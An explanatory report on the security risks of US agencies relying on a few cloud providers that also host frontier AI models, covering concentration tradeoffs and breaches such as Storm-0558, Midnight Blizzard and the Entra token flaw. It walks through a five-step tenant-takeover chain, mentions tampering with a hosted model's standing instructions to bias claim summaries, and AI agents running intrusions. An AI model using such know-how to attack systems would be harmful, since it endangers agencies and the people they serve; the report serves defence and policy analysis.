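# Security risks when government agencies depend on private cloud providers that host frontier AI systems

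## What do agencies depend on when they use a commercial cloud that hosts frontier AI?

Government agencies in many countries use cloud computing, which means renting computers, storage and software that run in another company's data centres. In the United States, a few providers, above all Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google, supply most of the basic computing infrastructure. These firms also run frontier models, the most capable general AI models, and sell access to them. An agency that buys both services from the same provider keeps its records, staff logins and AI tools on one company's systems. A flaw in those systems then puts the agency at risk, and quite possibly many other agencies at the same time.

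*Cloud Computing* (2026), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, defines cloud computing as on-demand access to "shared pools of configurable computing resources", a definition it takes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The most relevant part of this definition for security is that the resources are shared.

### What the agency rents

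A hypothetical agency pays monthly disability benefits to two million people. It takes claims through a website and stores medical records. It can buy services from a cloud provider at three levels.

With infrastructure as a service, the lowest level, the agency rents servers, storage and networking that the provider runs. The agency installs its own operating system and programs, such as a payment program it has used since the 1990s. With platform as a service, the next level, the provider also runs the operating system and supplies programming tools, which the agency's developers use to build applications such as a claims website. With software as a service, the agency rents a finished program, such as email or a personnel records system. The provider takes on more of the security work at each level, but never all of it. GAO notes that even with finished software, the two sides generally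 share responsibility for the data and for controlling who logs in.

Whatever the benefits agency buys, it gets a tenant, which is its own area within a cloud that many customers share. The separation between tenants is mostly software. Two customers' programs can run on the same physical server while the provider's code keeps them apart.

The provider's management layer, called the control plane, sits above the tenants. When an administrator at the agency creates a database, copies a disk or gives a colleague access, the request goes to the control plane, which carries it out. An intruder who can give orders there can have the database of medical records copied without breaking into it.

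Agencies depend on the identity service to determine which people and programs can use their systems. When a claims officer types a password and confirms the login on a phone, the identity service checks both and issues a token, a kind of digital pass, which it signs with a secret called a signing key. The email system, the claims website and the AI assistant trust that signature, so they accept the token without requiring the password again. Programs log in too. The monthly payment run, for example, has its own account, called an application identity, which doesn't belong to any person. This arrangement is convenient, but it makes all these systems depend on one service to identify users and programs correctly.

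An agency that adds a hosted AI model to its cloud depends on new layers as well as the existing ones. *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*, a 2026 brief by Sara Ann Brackett for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, lists the foundations that an AI service needs: processing power, storage, activity logs, and control over who may use what. The storage holds the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The provider then adds software that loads the model and scales it to demand, and gateways through which users send requests.

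### Commercial, government and classified regions

Providers divide their clouds into regions. In a commercial region, the benefits agency would use the same data centres and services as a supermarket chain. A government region has its own data centres and extra rules on staff and location. Only US citizens manage AWS's version, GovCloud, according to *Compute at Scale* (2023), a survey of the data centre industry. Microsoft has government regions in Arizona, Texas and Virginia, and two more for the Defense Department alone.

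Classified work goes to another set of regions. The Defense Department grades cloud services by "impact level". Its public list of approved services, the DoD Cyber Exchange, places GovCloud at levels 4 and 5 and a separate AWS Secret Region at level 6. The same company runs all of these regions, with different staff and buildings for each kind.

Much government work runs in commercial cloud regions rather than government ones. FedRAMP, the US programme that assesses the security of cloud services before federal agencies use them, publishes a count of authorizations, the official decisions that a system's remaining risk is acceptable. AWS's main commercial regions have 105 authorizations, while its government regions, GovCloud, have 83. Microsoft's commercial Azure cloud has 87, and Azure Government has 68.

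### How a frontier model reaches an agency

The benefits agency, for example, could use the cloud's own model service to summarise medical files. The agency's program sends a file to a model run by the provider and gets a summary back, using the agency's existing logins and billing account. The agency never holds the model weights. FedScoop reported in 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic were offering their models to government through platforms such as Microsoft's commercial Azure cloud and AWS while they waited for their own accreditation.

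The agency can also buy the AI developer's own product. FedRAMP now lists OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise and Google's Gemini for Government, with one authorization each, and xAI's Grok for Government, with none so far. According to GSA, FedRAMP began prioritizing such AI chat services in August 2025. Buying direct adds a supplier without necessarily removing the cloud provider because, as Brackett points out, frontier AI companies have partnered with cloud providers to get computing power.

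An agency may also get the model through software it already has. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, is an assistant built into Word, Outlook and the rest of Microsoft's office suite. A claims officer who asks it to draft a letter doesn't choose the cloud or the model, and may never learn which developer's model wrote the draft.

An agency can also combine its own software with models from several companies. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the rest of the government, built a chatbot that lets staff choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It now sells other agencies access to a platform named USAi.

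In late 2026, there is no clear division between the companies that develop frontier models and those that host them. Google runs its own Gemini models. Microsoft and AWS have both carried models from outside developers, and agencies can buy OpenAI's models directly, through resellers or through cloud marketplaces under GSA's newest agreement. *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors*, a bulletin from Deltek, which tracks government contracts, reports that the Defense Department reached agreements in May 2026 with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle for its classified networks. Anthropic is not in that group, although Government Executive (2025) had named it among four developers with a Defense Department contract the summer before. FedRAMP's public list names products but not the models inside them, so outsiders cannot use it to check whether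 a particular GPT or Claude model runs in a particular government region, which makes it harder to work out what a single fault would affect.

### How concentrated the dependence is

Nobody knows exactly what the federal government spends on cloud services. GAO estimates that contract spending rose over ten years from $2.3 billion to over $10 billion a year. But it judged the government's contract database too imprecise to calculate a total, because officials can enter only one product code per contract. If the benefits agency signs a $50 million contract for a new claims system and $15 million of that is cloud hosting, the database records no cloud spending. When a contract with a cloud code includes other things, the database counts those as cloud spending too.

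Private estimates are larger than GAO's. Deltek found $4.6 billion of federal spending on cloud-related engineering alone in fiscal 2023 and called it a quarter of the market it could identify, which implies a total of around $18 billion. Most of the difference is probably due to what each counts as "cloud".

Market share figures are even less reliable. Deltek found that large businesses took 78 percent of federal spending on rented machines and 70 percent on rented platforms in fiscal 2023. "Large businesses" is a wider group than three cloud providers, though Deltek's *Insights to Win More Federal Cloud Contracts* describes a handful of big providers as dominating both markets. The market for finished software, which agencies buy most, is more open. Deltek's *How are Small Businesses Faring in the Federal Cloud Market?* (2026) credits finished software with helping small firms, which took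 $4.4 billion of federal cloud spending of all kinds in fiscal 2025. Worldwide, AWS, Microsoft and Google together held 67 percent of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*, but that figure is not specific to the US government.

*New Study Shows Microsoft Holds 85% Market Share in U.S. Public Sector* (2021), an announcement by the technology trade association CCIA, reports a figure that calls for more caution. The study is five years old and covered only office productivity software, and CCIA commissioned it jointly with Google, which sells a competing product. The figure has some bearing on AI, since whoever supplies the office software is well placed to supply the assistant inside it.

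FedRAMP's counts are better evidence of dependence than any of the spending figures because each count is for a specific service. FedRAMP defines authorizations as the total number of approval letters that agencies have issued for a service. According to Knox Systems, a vendor in this market, "reuses" also include approvals of other products that depend on the service.

| Service | Authorizations | Reuses |
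|---|---|---|
| AWS US East/West (commercial) | 105 | 1,099 |
| Microsoft 365 Government Community Cloud | 95 | 420 |
| Azure Commercial Cloud | 87 | 580 |
| AWS GovCloud | 83 | 1,158 |
| Azure Government | 68 | 470 |
| Google Cloud Platform | 27 | 414 |
| Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, government | 18 | 47 |
| IBM Cloud for Government | 4 | 14 |

The list has 648 entries, but some are products that run on the big clouds, such as "Databricks on AWS GovCloud" and Snowflake's "The Data Cloud on Azure Government". The benefits agency could buy its case-management tool, data analysis and video calls from three small companies and still lose all three when one AWS region stops. Agencies also rely heavily on some suppliers outside the big clouds. One identity service from Okta has 656 reuses, more than either Azure cloud.

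A small agency can have very little variety in its cloud services. FedRAMP's *Office of Government Ethics* page lists four authorized services for that office, two of them from Microsoft. But these figures are tallies of authorization letters, so a letter for a month-long trial counts the same as one for a system that pays pensions. They don't show how much data an agency has moved or how much losing the service would disrupt its work.

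### How the dependence arose

Agencies moved to commercial clouds partly because of policy. In 2010 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agency spending, introduced "Cloud First", which required agencies to move their computing to cloud services where feasible. Agencies were slow to comply. In 2014 GAO reviewed seven of them and found that they had not assessed about two thirds of their technology investments for a move. A gentler strategy, Cloud Smart, followed in 2019 and put more weight on purchasing and staff skills. By 2019, 13 agencies had saved $291 million from cloud services. In December 2022 the Defense Department awarded its main cloud contract to Microsoft, AWS, Google and Oracle (*Systemic Risk and Vulnerability Analysis of Multi-cloud Environments*, 2023), so even the largest buyer in government spread its business over only four firms.

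Generous offers from providers also contributed to agencies' dependence. Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services to the government in the early 2020s, according to AllMind AI's *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, a summary of reporting by the news organisation ProPublica. The summary treats such offers as a route to lock-in and higher costs later.

The AI deals of 2025 were cheaper than earlier ones. GSA obtained ChatGPT for $1 per agency and Gemini for 47 cents through its OneGov purchasing programme. GSA (2025) announced Claude for $1 to all three branches of government, and then Grok for 42 cents (GSA, 2025). Microsoft gave millions of existing G5 licence holders up to 12 months of free Copilot (Bloomberg Government, *Microsoft to Offer US Over $6b in Savings on Cloud Services*, 2025). AWS offered $1 billion in credits that agencies can use until the end of 2028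 (Particle, *GSA Secures $1 Billion AWS Credit Through 2028 Under OneGov*).

Then the introductory prices began to run out. In August 2026 FedScoop reported that the ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude deals would expire the next month with no public plan to replace them. From October, GSA's new agreement with OpenAI replaced the $1 price with a charge for each unit of text the models process, at half the normal rate. By late November, Claude was on similar terms at 40 percent off, while Gemini and Grok would still cost less than a dollar per agency until early 2027, according to GSA's *Buy SI* page. (GSA now writes "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI".)

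GSA says agencies wanted to try the tools before committing to a long purchase, and that paying by use is the natural next step once the tools are part of daily work. This fits an ordinary free trial, but a supplier trying to make agencies dependent would do the same thing, and the two are hard to tell apart from outside. By GSA's count, the AI agreements have widened access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees, so a lot of daily work is now billed by use.

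Not every term increases lock-in. *Accelerating AI adoption for the US government* (Microsoft, 2025) includes a waiver of the company's fees for moving data out of its cloud, which makes leaving a little cheaper. But an agency that left would also have to rebuild programs written for its old provider's services and retrain the people who run them. Keeping a second provider in reserve means paying for a second set of skills.

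### What can go wrong

Security specialists sort possible harms into losses of confidentiality (exposure of data), integrity (tampering) and availability (loss of service). Brackett applies the same terms to AI running in a cloud.

For the benefits agency, exposure would mean that somebody copies two million people's medical records. If the agency uses a hosted model, somebody could also read the files and questions that staff have sent to it. Theft of the model weights would be exposure too, though it would harm the developer first.

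Tampering is harder to notice because the systems keep working. An intruder might change the bank details on a few thousand payments, or alter the standing instructions of the model that summarises claims so that it leaves out evidence that supports the applicant. The agency may find out only when people appeal.

An agency can lose service without an intrusion. The payment run can stop because of a faulty update at the provider, an expired contract, or a developer's decision to retire a model that the claims process relies on.

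One stolen administrator account can be enough for all three, because an account that can copy a database through the control plane can usually change or delete it too. The remedies can also conflict. If the benefits agency suspects on the 28th of the month that an intruder is inside its tenant, shutting the tenant down is the surest way to stop the copying, but it would also stop the payments due on the 1st.

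## Does concentrating agencies on a few platforms make them safer or more exposed?

Moving many agencies onto a few platforms probably reduces the number of breaches in an ordinary year, but it also creates a small chance that a single breach will reach most of them at once. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends mainly on how well agencies would protect their own systems and how often a platform fails, and there are no public figures for either.

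### The case for a few platforms

Most agencies can't hire the people they would need to defend themselves. In *Cloud Security*, a primer for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Maurer and Hinck (2020) argue that most governments and companies struggle to protect their systems, and that very few have security teams as good as a major cloud provider's. Their evidence is mostly the informed opinion of practitioners, such as Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, about organisations in general, rather than a count of breaches at agencies.

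Repairs are also quicker on a shared platform. Suppose fifty agencies run the same database program on their own servers, and somebody finds a flaw in it. Each agency has to notice the announcement, test the fix and install it, and the slowest may take months. A provider that runs the database as a service can fix the flaw for all fifty at once.

A provider also sees attacks on all its customers. *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk* (Geer, Jardine and Leverett, 2020) makes this point with antivirus software, whose makers face more than 350,000 new malicious programs a day. A company with more users comes across each new program sooner. In one older study the paper cites, commercial antivirus stopped 62 percent of malicious programs on first contact and up to another 16.5 percent within a month. In the same way, a cloud provider that spots a strange login at one agency in the morning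 can warn the other forty-nine by the afternoon.

Data on exposure is mixed. Cyentia's *Cloud Risk Surface Report* found that machines in organisations' own data centres were 13 times more likely to appear on blacklists of suspicious addresses than machines at any top cloud provider. But it also found that firms were over twice as likely to have serious exposures on their most valuable systems when those systems were in the cloud. Both findings can be true if providers secure their machines well but customers don't secure the systems they run on them.

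Default settings seem to matter a lot. Figures from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, show overly open firewalls in 83 percent of AWS accounts and 34 percent of Google Cloud accounts. The Alliance attributes part of the gap to Google's safer defaults. A provider that changes a default can protect thousands of customers who would never have changed it themselves.

### The case against

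Geer, Jardine and Leverett treat cyber risk as the product of three numbers: the chance of an attack, the chance that it succeeds, and the damage if it does. Concentration can make any single attack on a customer less likely to succeed and still raise the overall risk, because a big platform attracts more attackers and its failure does more damage. An agency that moves to a big platform also loses whatever protection it had from being obscure.

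Maurer and Hinck accept this. They named the problem after Goldfinger, the film villain who plots against Fort Knox, and in 2020 they called it hypothetical. It became less hypothetical in 2023, when intruders used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read government email.

*Critical Infrastructure and the Cloud* (Zuo, Sherman and colleagues, 2023), written for the Atlantic Council's Cyber Statecraft Initiative, describes two properties that distinguish cloud risk from the risk of many separate systems. It doesn't advise anyone to leave the cloud.

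Cloud providers reuse the same few components across almost all their customers, so many services depend on each one, a property called compounded dependence. In December 2020 an error in allocating storage to Google's user-identity service made Gmail, Google Drive and YouTube unavailable worldwide for about 45 minutes, although the fault was not in any of those products. A month earlier, AWS had overloaded a data-collection service while adding capacity to it. The failure spread to a login service that AWS's own status page relied on, so the company had difficulty telling customers what was wrong. Both were common-mode failures, in which one fault hits many organisations because they rely on the same component.

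Several kinds of shared component can carry a fault from one place to many agencies:

- If the identity service wrongly accepts an intruder, every system that trusts it does too. If it stops, staff can't log in to databases that are working perfectly well.
- With a stolen signing key, an intruder can make login tokens for any tenant that trusts the key, without knowing a single password.
- Update channels deliver the provider's new code to many customers by one route, and they deliver faulty or malicious code just as efficiently.
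- Some of the provider's administrators can act on many tenants through the control plane, and anyone who takes over one of their accounts can do the same.
- A backup or scheduling tool from an outside company may have an application identity in the tenant of every agency that connected it. A break-in at that company, which may be quite small, can open all of them.

Rival providers also share some components. AWS and IBM have both used Xen, a program that divides physical servers among customers. Brackett's brief for the Atlantic Council describes a July 2025 flaw in an NVIDIA software kit for AI hosting that affected customers whichever cloud they used.

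The other property is delegated control and visibility. An agency that rents its computing lets the provider decide how to build and change it, and loses sight of most of those decisions. With its own data centre, the agency could in principle trace where its records go, though Zuo and colleagues admit that few organisations do. In a cloud, it has to rely on its contract and whatever the provider discloses. Some banks told the US Treasury that they did not learn how many of a provider's data centres they relied on until something went wrong. After an intrusion, the provider may hold the activity logs an agency needs, mixed with other customers' data.

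Poor visibility also weakens providers' incentive to be secure. Schneier on Security's *The Misaligned Incentives for Cloud Security* (2021) calls cloud security a "lemons market", economists' term for a market, like the one for used cars, where buyers can't tell good products from bad. If the benefits agency can't tell which provider is safer, it won't pay more for the safer one, so providers have less reason to spend money on security.

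### The older argument about Windows

Security specialists had much the same argument about Windows in the 2000s. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) compared computers running Windows to a monoculture, a crop of a single variety that one disease can wipe out. They argued that self-spreading programs such as Slammer moved fast because nearly every machine had the same flaws. At the time, Windows made up 94 percent of consumer operating software sold in the United States.

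They also distinguished spare capacity from variety. A second identical server helps when a disk breaks, but not against an attack that works on both. They proposed a rule that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry. CCIA, the trade association whose later study of Microsoft's market share appears above, published the report. It had already warned about software monopolies during the antitrust case against Microsoft, though it said the authors reached their conclusions independently.

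Critics of the case against monoculture replied mostly about cost. When Geer restated the case in *Monoculture* (2003), Dave Aucsmith answered that airlines standardise their fleets to make them cheaper to buy and maintain, rather than buying many types of aircraft in case one has a design defect. This is a fair point about budgets, but people waiting for a disability payment can't turn to another provider, as passengers can when an airline's planes are grounded.

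Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, suggested that popular products attract extra attacks, a "monoculture penalty" that buyers often accept for the sake of compatibility. Businesses did accept it because, as eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* reported, they expected variety to cost more than it saved. Microsoft added some variety within Windows Vista by scrambling the layout of its code, so that one attack would not work identically on every computer.

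Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, found three flaws in the 2003 argument against software monoculture that he had helped to make. First, computers with the same software still differ in their firewalls, settings and updates, which is partly why the Storm worm infected at most 10 million machines out of more than a billion. Second, one system set up by experts is safer than two set up by people who know each less well. Third, two varieties are little better than one. He still thought monoculture dangerous, but considered protecting existing infrastructure more important. Securosis' *Ranum's Right, for the Wrong Reasons* (2010) added that much of the 2003 argument had rested on Microsoft's poor security culture, which had since improved.

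Schneier's point about expertise applies well to the cloud, since a large provider employs the kind of experts he had in mind. The point about local differences applies less well, because tenants have different settings but rely on the same identity service for logins and the same control plane for management.

"CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" (2003) argues that a society can defend a unique, valuable target by concentrating people and money on it, but that failures that spread from one ordinary computer to the next are a greater concern. A large cloud is a single target worth guarding heavily, and a fault in it can also spread to all its customers.

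### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Fifty agencies each run their own systems, and each has a 4 percent chance of a breach in any year, independent of the others. On average, two agencies are breached each year. The chance that all fifty are breached in the same year is negligible.

Now suppose all fifty agencies move to one platform, where better tools and staff cut each agency's chance of a breach through its own mistakes to 1 percent a year. That gives an average of half a breach a year across the fifty. The platform itself also has a 1 percent chance each year of failing and exposing all fifty agencies, which adds another half a breach to the average. The total is about one breach a year, half the old figure, but the chance of a breach of all fifty at once has risen from practically zero to 1 percent a year.

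| Invented case | Average breaches a year | Chance of losing all fifty |
|---|---|---|
| Separate systems, 4% risk each | 2 | practically nil |
| One platform: 1% from own mistakes, 1% platform failure | about 1 | 1 in 100 |
| One platform, but it fails 3% of the time | about 2 | 3 in 100 |
| One platform, but own mistakes stay at 3% | about 2 | 1 in 100 |
| Separate, well-run systems, 2% risk each | 1 | practically nil |
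| Separate systems that share a flaw: 3% own risk, 1% from the flaw | about 2 | 1 in 100 |
| Two independent platforms, 25 agencies on each | about 1 | 1 in 10,000 |

The platform stops being safer on average once it fails about 3 percent of the time, or once agencies make nearly as many mistakes on it as they did on their own systems. Agencies that were already good at security gain little from it. If separate systems each carry a 2 percent risk, they match the platform's average without the chance of a disaster.

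The case for a shared platform is stronger if the separate systems were never really independent. Fifty agencies may run their own servers but still use the same operating system and remote-access product. If a quarter of each agency's 4 percent risk comes from one shared flaw that would hit all fifty, they already face a one-in-a-hundred chance of being compromised together. Moving to the platform would then halve their average risk without raising that chance.

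Using averages also means treating the loss of fifty agencies together as exactly fifty times as bad as losing one. It could well be worse, because there would not be enough investigators for all of them. In the basic case, the platform's advantage disappears if a joint loss does three times the harm of fifty separate breaches. Insurers have the same difficulty. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) explains that they depend on spreading risk across many customers, which stops working if one cloud failure causes most of the claims at once.

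The two-platform case suggests that Schneier was too pessimistic about adding a second system, at least for agencies that can be divided between two independent suppliers. But he was right about a single network that contains both systems. If each of the fifty agencies needs both platforms to do its work, a failure of either platform stops them all, and the chance of that is about 2 percent.

An agency deciding alone will usually move to a shared platform, because its own risk drops from 4 percent to about 2 percent and it isn't responsible for the risk of many agencies failing together. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on British financial regulation, describes how concentration turns "individually reasonable decisions into a collective vulnerability". Cloud concentration led Britain to create a regime for critical third parties, the suppliers whose failure could hurt many financial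 firms at once.

A platform's good record doesn't settle whether concentration makes agencies safer either. A platform with a 1 percent yearly risk of failure has a 90 percent chance of going ten years without one, and a platform with a 3 percent risk still has a 74 percent chance. Ten years without a failure is therefore weak evidence of which risk a platform carries, yet whether concentration is safer depends on that difference. Governments also lack an agreed way to measure the problem. After an exercise with officials from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy called for common definitions and metrics.

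### What AI-run attacks do to these numbers

AI agents that carry out intrusions will probably raise the 4 percent yearly breach risk for separate systems before they raise the risk for a shared platform. Having to study each agency's network and plan for it used to slow intruders down. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review by Australia's national science agency, finds that AI reduces the skill and time this work takes, though attackers still need access to the target and some judgement. Agencies too small to justify a week of a skilled person's work may become targets if an AI agent can do it in an hour. If the risk doubles to 8 percent, separate systems would suffer four breaches a year, which strengthens the case for a shared platform.

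When many customers use the same platform, they are more likely to make the same mistakes. Even without AI agents, one person who scanned for a common error in AWS storage settings reached the data of more than thirty organisations, including the bank Capital One. An agent can run such a search continuously and then exploit what it finds.

The platform's own risk depends on how many serious attempts it faces. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success. A hundred attempts a year give a yearly risk of about 1 percent, and three hundred give about 3 percent, the point where the platform loses its advantage. AI makes attacks easier to attempt, so the number of attempts may be the assumption most likely to fail. But the arithmetic treats attempts as independent, and repeating a failed attack usually doesn't give the attacker a new, independent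 chance of success. The provider also learns from failed attacks and can use AI to look for flaws in its own code.

AI could also increase the damage from a platform failure. Human attackers with a master key to fifty agencies would have to choose where to start, and defenders might notice them before they reached the tenth, whereas AI agents could work through all fifty in parallel. There is little evidence on this so far. Thapa and colleagues drew on 157 sources about new attack and defence capabilities but only 23 about failures that spread between systems.

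Even agencies that stay off the shared cloud may end up with the same flaws, because they use the same few AI models to write and check their software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an old experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which programs people had written independently failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated it with 48 programs from five AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages, and again found substantial common failures. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that telling AI systems to vary their work might be enough to reduce such failures. The coding experiment gives some reason to doubt this, since programs written with different models and in different languages still had many failures in common.

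## What did earlier breaches of shared platforms show?

The best-documented breaches of platforms that governments share began with ordinary mistakes, such as an old key that nobody retired or a test account with a weak login. How customers shared the platform then determined how many of them an intruder could reach. The clearest cases date from 2023 to 2025 and all involve Microsoft, so they are better evidence about its systems than about cloud providers in general.

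### Storm-0558 and the stolen signing key

In May 2023 hackers began reading email at the State Department, the Commerce Department and the House of Representatives without needing passwords. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and investigators link it to the Chinese government. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board, which the government has since closed, included officials and private experts and investigated major cyber incidents.

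The intruders had a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts, the kind people use for personal email. They used it to forge login tokens for the people whose mail they wanted. Several things had to go wrong before this could work against a government department in 2023:

1. Microsoft kept the key too long. It had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but put this off. It was still replacing consumer keys by hand, and that year it stopped replacing them at all after a large cloud outage linked to the manual process. No alarm told staff that old keys were still active.
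2. Storm-0558 obtained the key, by a route that investigators could not establish.
3. Microsoft's business email accepted the key. Customers had asked for a single place to look up the valid keys for both consumer and business accounts. Microsoft built one, but didn't properly update the code that programs used to tell the two kinds of key apart.

Together, the key and the faulty check gave the intruders access to essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. The State Department had bought a licence designed for government agencies, but its mailboxes still accepted tokens signed with a consumer key.

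Storm-0558 used only a little of this access. It opened mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of which were in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, including some from staff who were preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing. Microsoft believes the group was selective partly to avoid detection. The login system would not have stopped it from opening mailboxes at a hundred more organisations.

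The State Department found the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security team had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", for unusual programs opening mailboxes. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only with its more expensive G5 licence. It had given false alarms before, and the activity it flagged in mid-June 2023 could have been innocent, but the team investigated and called Microsoft on 16 June. Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices, and took ten days to discover the forged tokens.

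The Commerce Department didn't have the G5 licence and learned of its own breach from Microsoft a week after State's call. Microsoft then switched on the fuller logs, but they recorded only new activity, so Commerce couldn't see what the intruders had done earlier. British investigators had the same problem. They spent two days collecting victims' devices because Microsoft's early advice pointed to the wrong kind of attack. Besides paying for the log, organisations needed staff who could analyse it as State did, and few had them.

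Sharing a platform did help once Microsoft knew which key to look for. Its own systems no longer used the key, so any token signed with it had to be forged, and Microsoft could search for these tokens across all its customers. It found the other 21 organisations this way. If each had run its own email, State's discovery would have protected only State until somebody repeated the investigation elsewhere. Microsoft had more trouble telling the victims, some of whom mistook its warnings for spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought the first email looked fraudulent and learned what had happened from the FBI a month later.

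Microsoft worked through 46 theories of how the key got out. In September 2023 it said that the key had probably been in a crash dump, a file saved when a program fails, and that the intruders had probably reached that file through an engineer's account. Soon afterwards Microsoft realised that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It corrected the statement only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. Until then, customers had reason to think that Microsoft knew how the intruders got in and had closed the route.

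The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It accepted that each failing might be understandable by itself, but based its judgment on the number of failings and on what rival providers were already doing. In one such failing, Microsoft had let an infected laptop from a newly acquired company onto its network in 2021. Among the rivals, Google kept a database of most of the tokens it issued, so it could detect a forged token by its missing entry. AWS and Oracle gave each customer separate keys. The board learned of these designs from the providers themselves, so the comparison shows that better designs were available but does not rule out comparable weaknesses at the rivals.

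Microsoft revoked the key, corrected the faulty check and replaced its other signing keys within weeks. Later in 2023 it gave more customers the fuller logs. By September 2024 it had moved its signing keys into hardware security modules, which are built to keep keys from being copied, and had automated key replacement. That change covered both the public and US government clouds, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*. Microsoft then began moving the signing services to machines that keep data encrypted during processing. Microsoft reports that by November 2025 it had moved about 95 percent of the signing services for business accounts.

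Microsoft's security chief, Charlie Bell, told The Hacker News that these changes defend against the routes "we suspect the actor used" (*Microsoft Secures MSA Signing*, 2025). Microsoft doesn't know how the key was stolen, so it can't confirm that it has closed the right route.

### Midnight Blizzard and the provider's own email

In November 2023, months after the first breach became public, Russian intelligence hackers whom Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard got into the company's corporate network. They tried a few common passwords on a small number of accounts, slowly enough to avoid lockouts, and sent their traffic through home internet connections. They guessed the password of an old test account that didn't require a second login step, such as a code from a phone.

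According to Microsoft, the intruders used a test account to take over an old test application that still had high-level access to the company's main systems. They created several new applications and a new user account to approve them. They then used the old application to give the new ones a role that allowed access to staff mailboxes, including those of people close to the chief executive.

The intruders read the email of senior leaders and of cybersecurity and legal staff, at first to find out what Microsoft knew about them. The company noticed the intrusion on 12 January 2024, after several weeks, by examining mailbox activity in its logs. A week later, Microsoft (2024) said it had no evidence of access to customer environments or source code. By March, however, the intruders had used information from the stolen email to reach some source code and internal systems. Some of the messages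 contained passwords and other secrets that customers had sent to Microsoft. Microsoft (2024) still reported no evidence that the intruders had broken into the systems it runs for customers.

Agencies were still at risk because those mailboxes contained their emails. Suppose the benefits agency had emailed a password to a Microsoft engineer while the two were fixing a fault in the payment system. Anyone who stole that email could try the password on the agency's tenant without finding a flaw in the cloud.

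The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates the defence of civilian federal networks, responded with an emergency directive that it made public in April 2024. The directive, *ED 24-02*, called the theft of this correspondence a "grave and unacceptable risk". Agencies with exposed passwords or keys had to replace them immediately, and had until 30 April to check their logs for misuse. Every affected agency also had to work out what its stolen emails contained and how much harm they could do. For this, they needed Microsoft to tell them which messages the intruders had taken.

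In the directive, CISA did not say how many agencies were affected or name any that the intruders went on to enter. HSToday's *CISA Retires Ten Emergency Directives* reports that CISA has since closed the directive because agencies had met its objectives and practices had changed.

Microsoft blamed old systems rather than a product flaw, and said its current rules would have required a second login step on such a test account. *Securing our future* (2026), a later Microsoft report that covers the same weaknesses, says the company has removed 1.4 million unused applications and that phishing-resistant logins now protect 99.97 percent of user-device pairs on its network. That is a big improvement, but Midnight Blizzard needed only one account. If Microsoft had 500,000 such pairs (an invented number), 150 would still lack this protection.

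### The Entra flaw that could have opened almost any tenant

Entra ID is Microsoft's identity service for business and government customers. In July 2025 the Dutch researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found that a token from a test tenant could give full control of other customers' tenants. In *One Token to rule them all*, Mollema traces the flaw (CVE-2025-55241) to two old parts of Microsoft's system.

One part of the flaw was an internal pass called an Actor token, which Exchange uses to fetch something from another Microsoft service on a user's behalf. Exchange attaches an unsigned note naming the user, so a single token can be used to impersonate anyone in the tenant for 24 hours. The other part was an old interface for managing Entra, which checked that the token was genuine but not that it came from the same tenant as the user named in the note.

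An attacker could have taken over the benefits agency in a few steps:

1. Get an Actor token in a tenant of the attacker's own.
2. Look up the agency's tenant number, which is public.
3. Find the internal number of any user at the agency. Microsoft assigned these numbers in sequence, so guessing one would take minutes to hours.
4. Use that user's identity to list the agency's administrators, then write a new note that names one of them.
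5. Create new accounts with full powers, and log in to the agency's email and databases.

The agency's own login rules would not have applied to these tokens. Reading the directory of staff, settings and permissions would have left no record. Changing it usually would have left one, but the change would have looked like the work of a real administrator.

The attack could also have spread from one customer to the next. When an organisation invites an outsider to share its files, its tenant stores that person's internal number. An attacker could have used the number to impersonate the guest in the guest's own tenant, found more guests there, and repeated the process. Mollema estimates that an attacker could have gathered enough information within minutes to compromise most tenants in the world. Nobody has tested this estimate, since Mollema tried the individual steps only in tenants that were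 open to testing.

Microsoft found no sign in its internal records that anyone had exploited the flaw, so this appears to have been a near miss. But an agency can't check that for itself, because its own logs would not record an outsider reading its directory.

An attacker in the public cloud probably could not have reached the separate government clouds, which use their own signing keys and should have rejected a token from an ordinary tenant. Mollema had no access to a government cloud and could not test this. An attacker who already had a tenant inside a government cloud could probably have reached other tenants there, though Mollema calls that speculation. Separation would not have protected the many agencies that use Microsoft's commercial Azure cloud.

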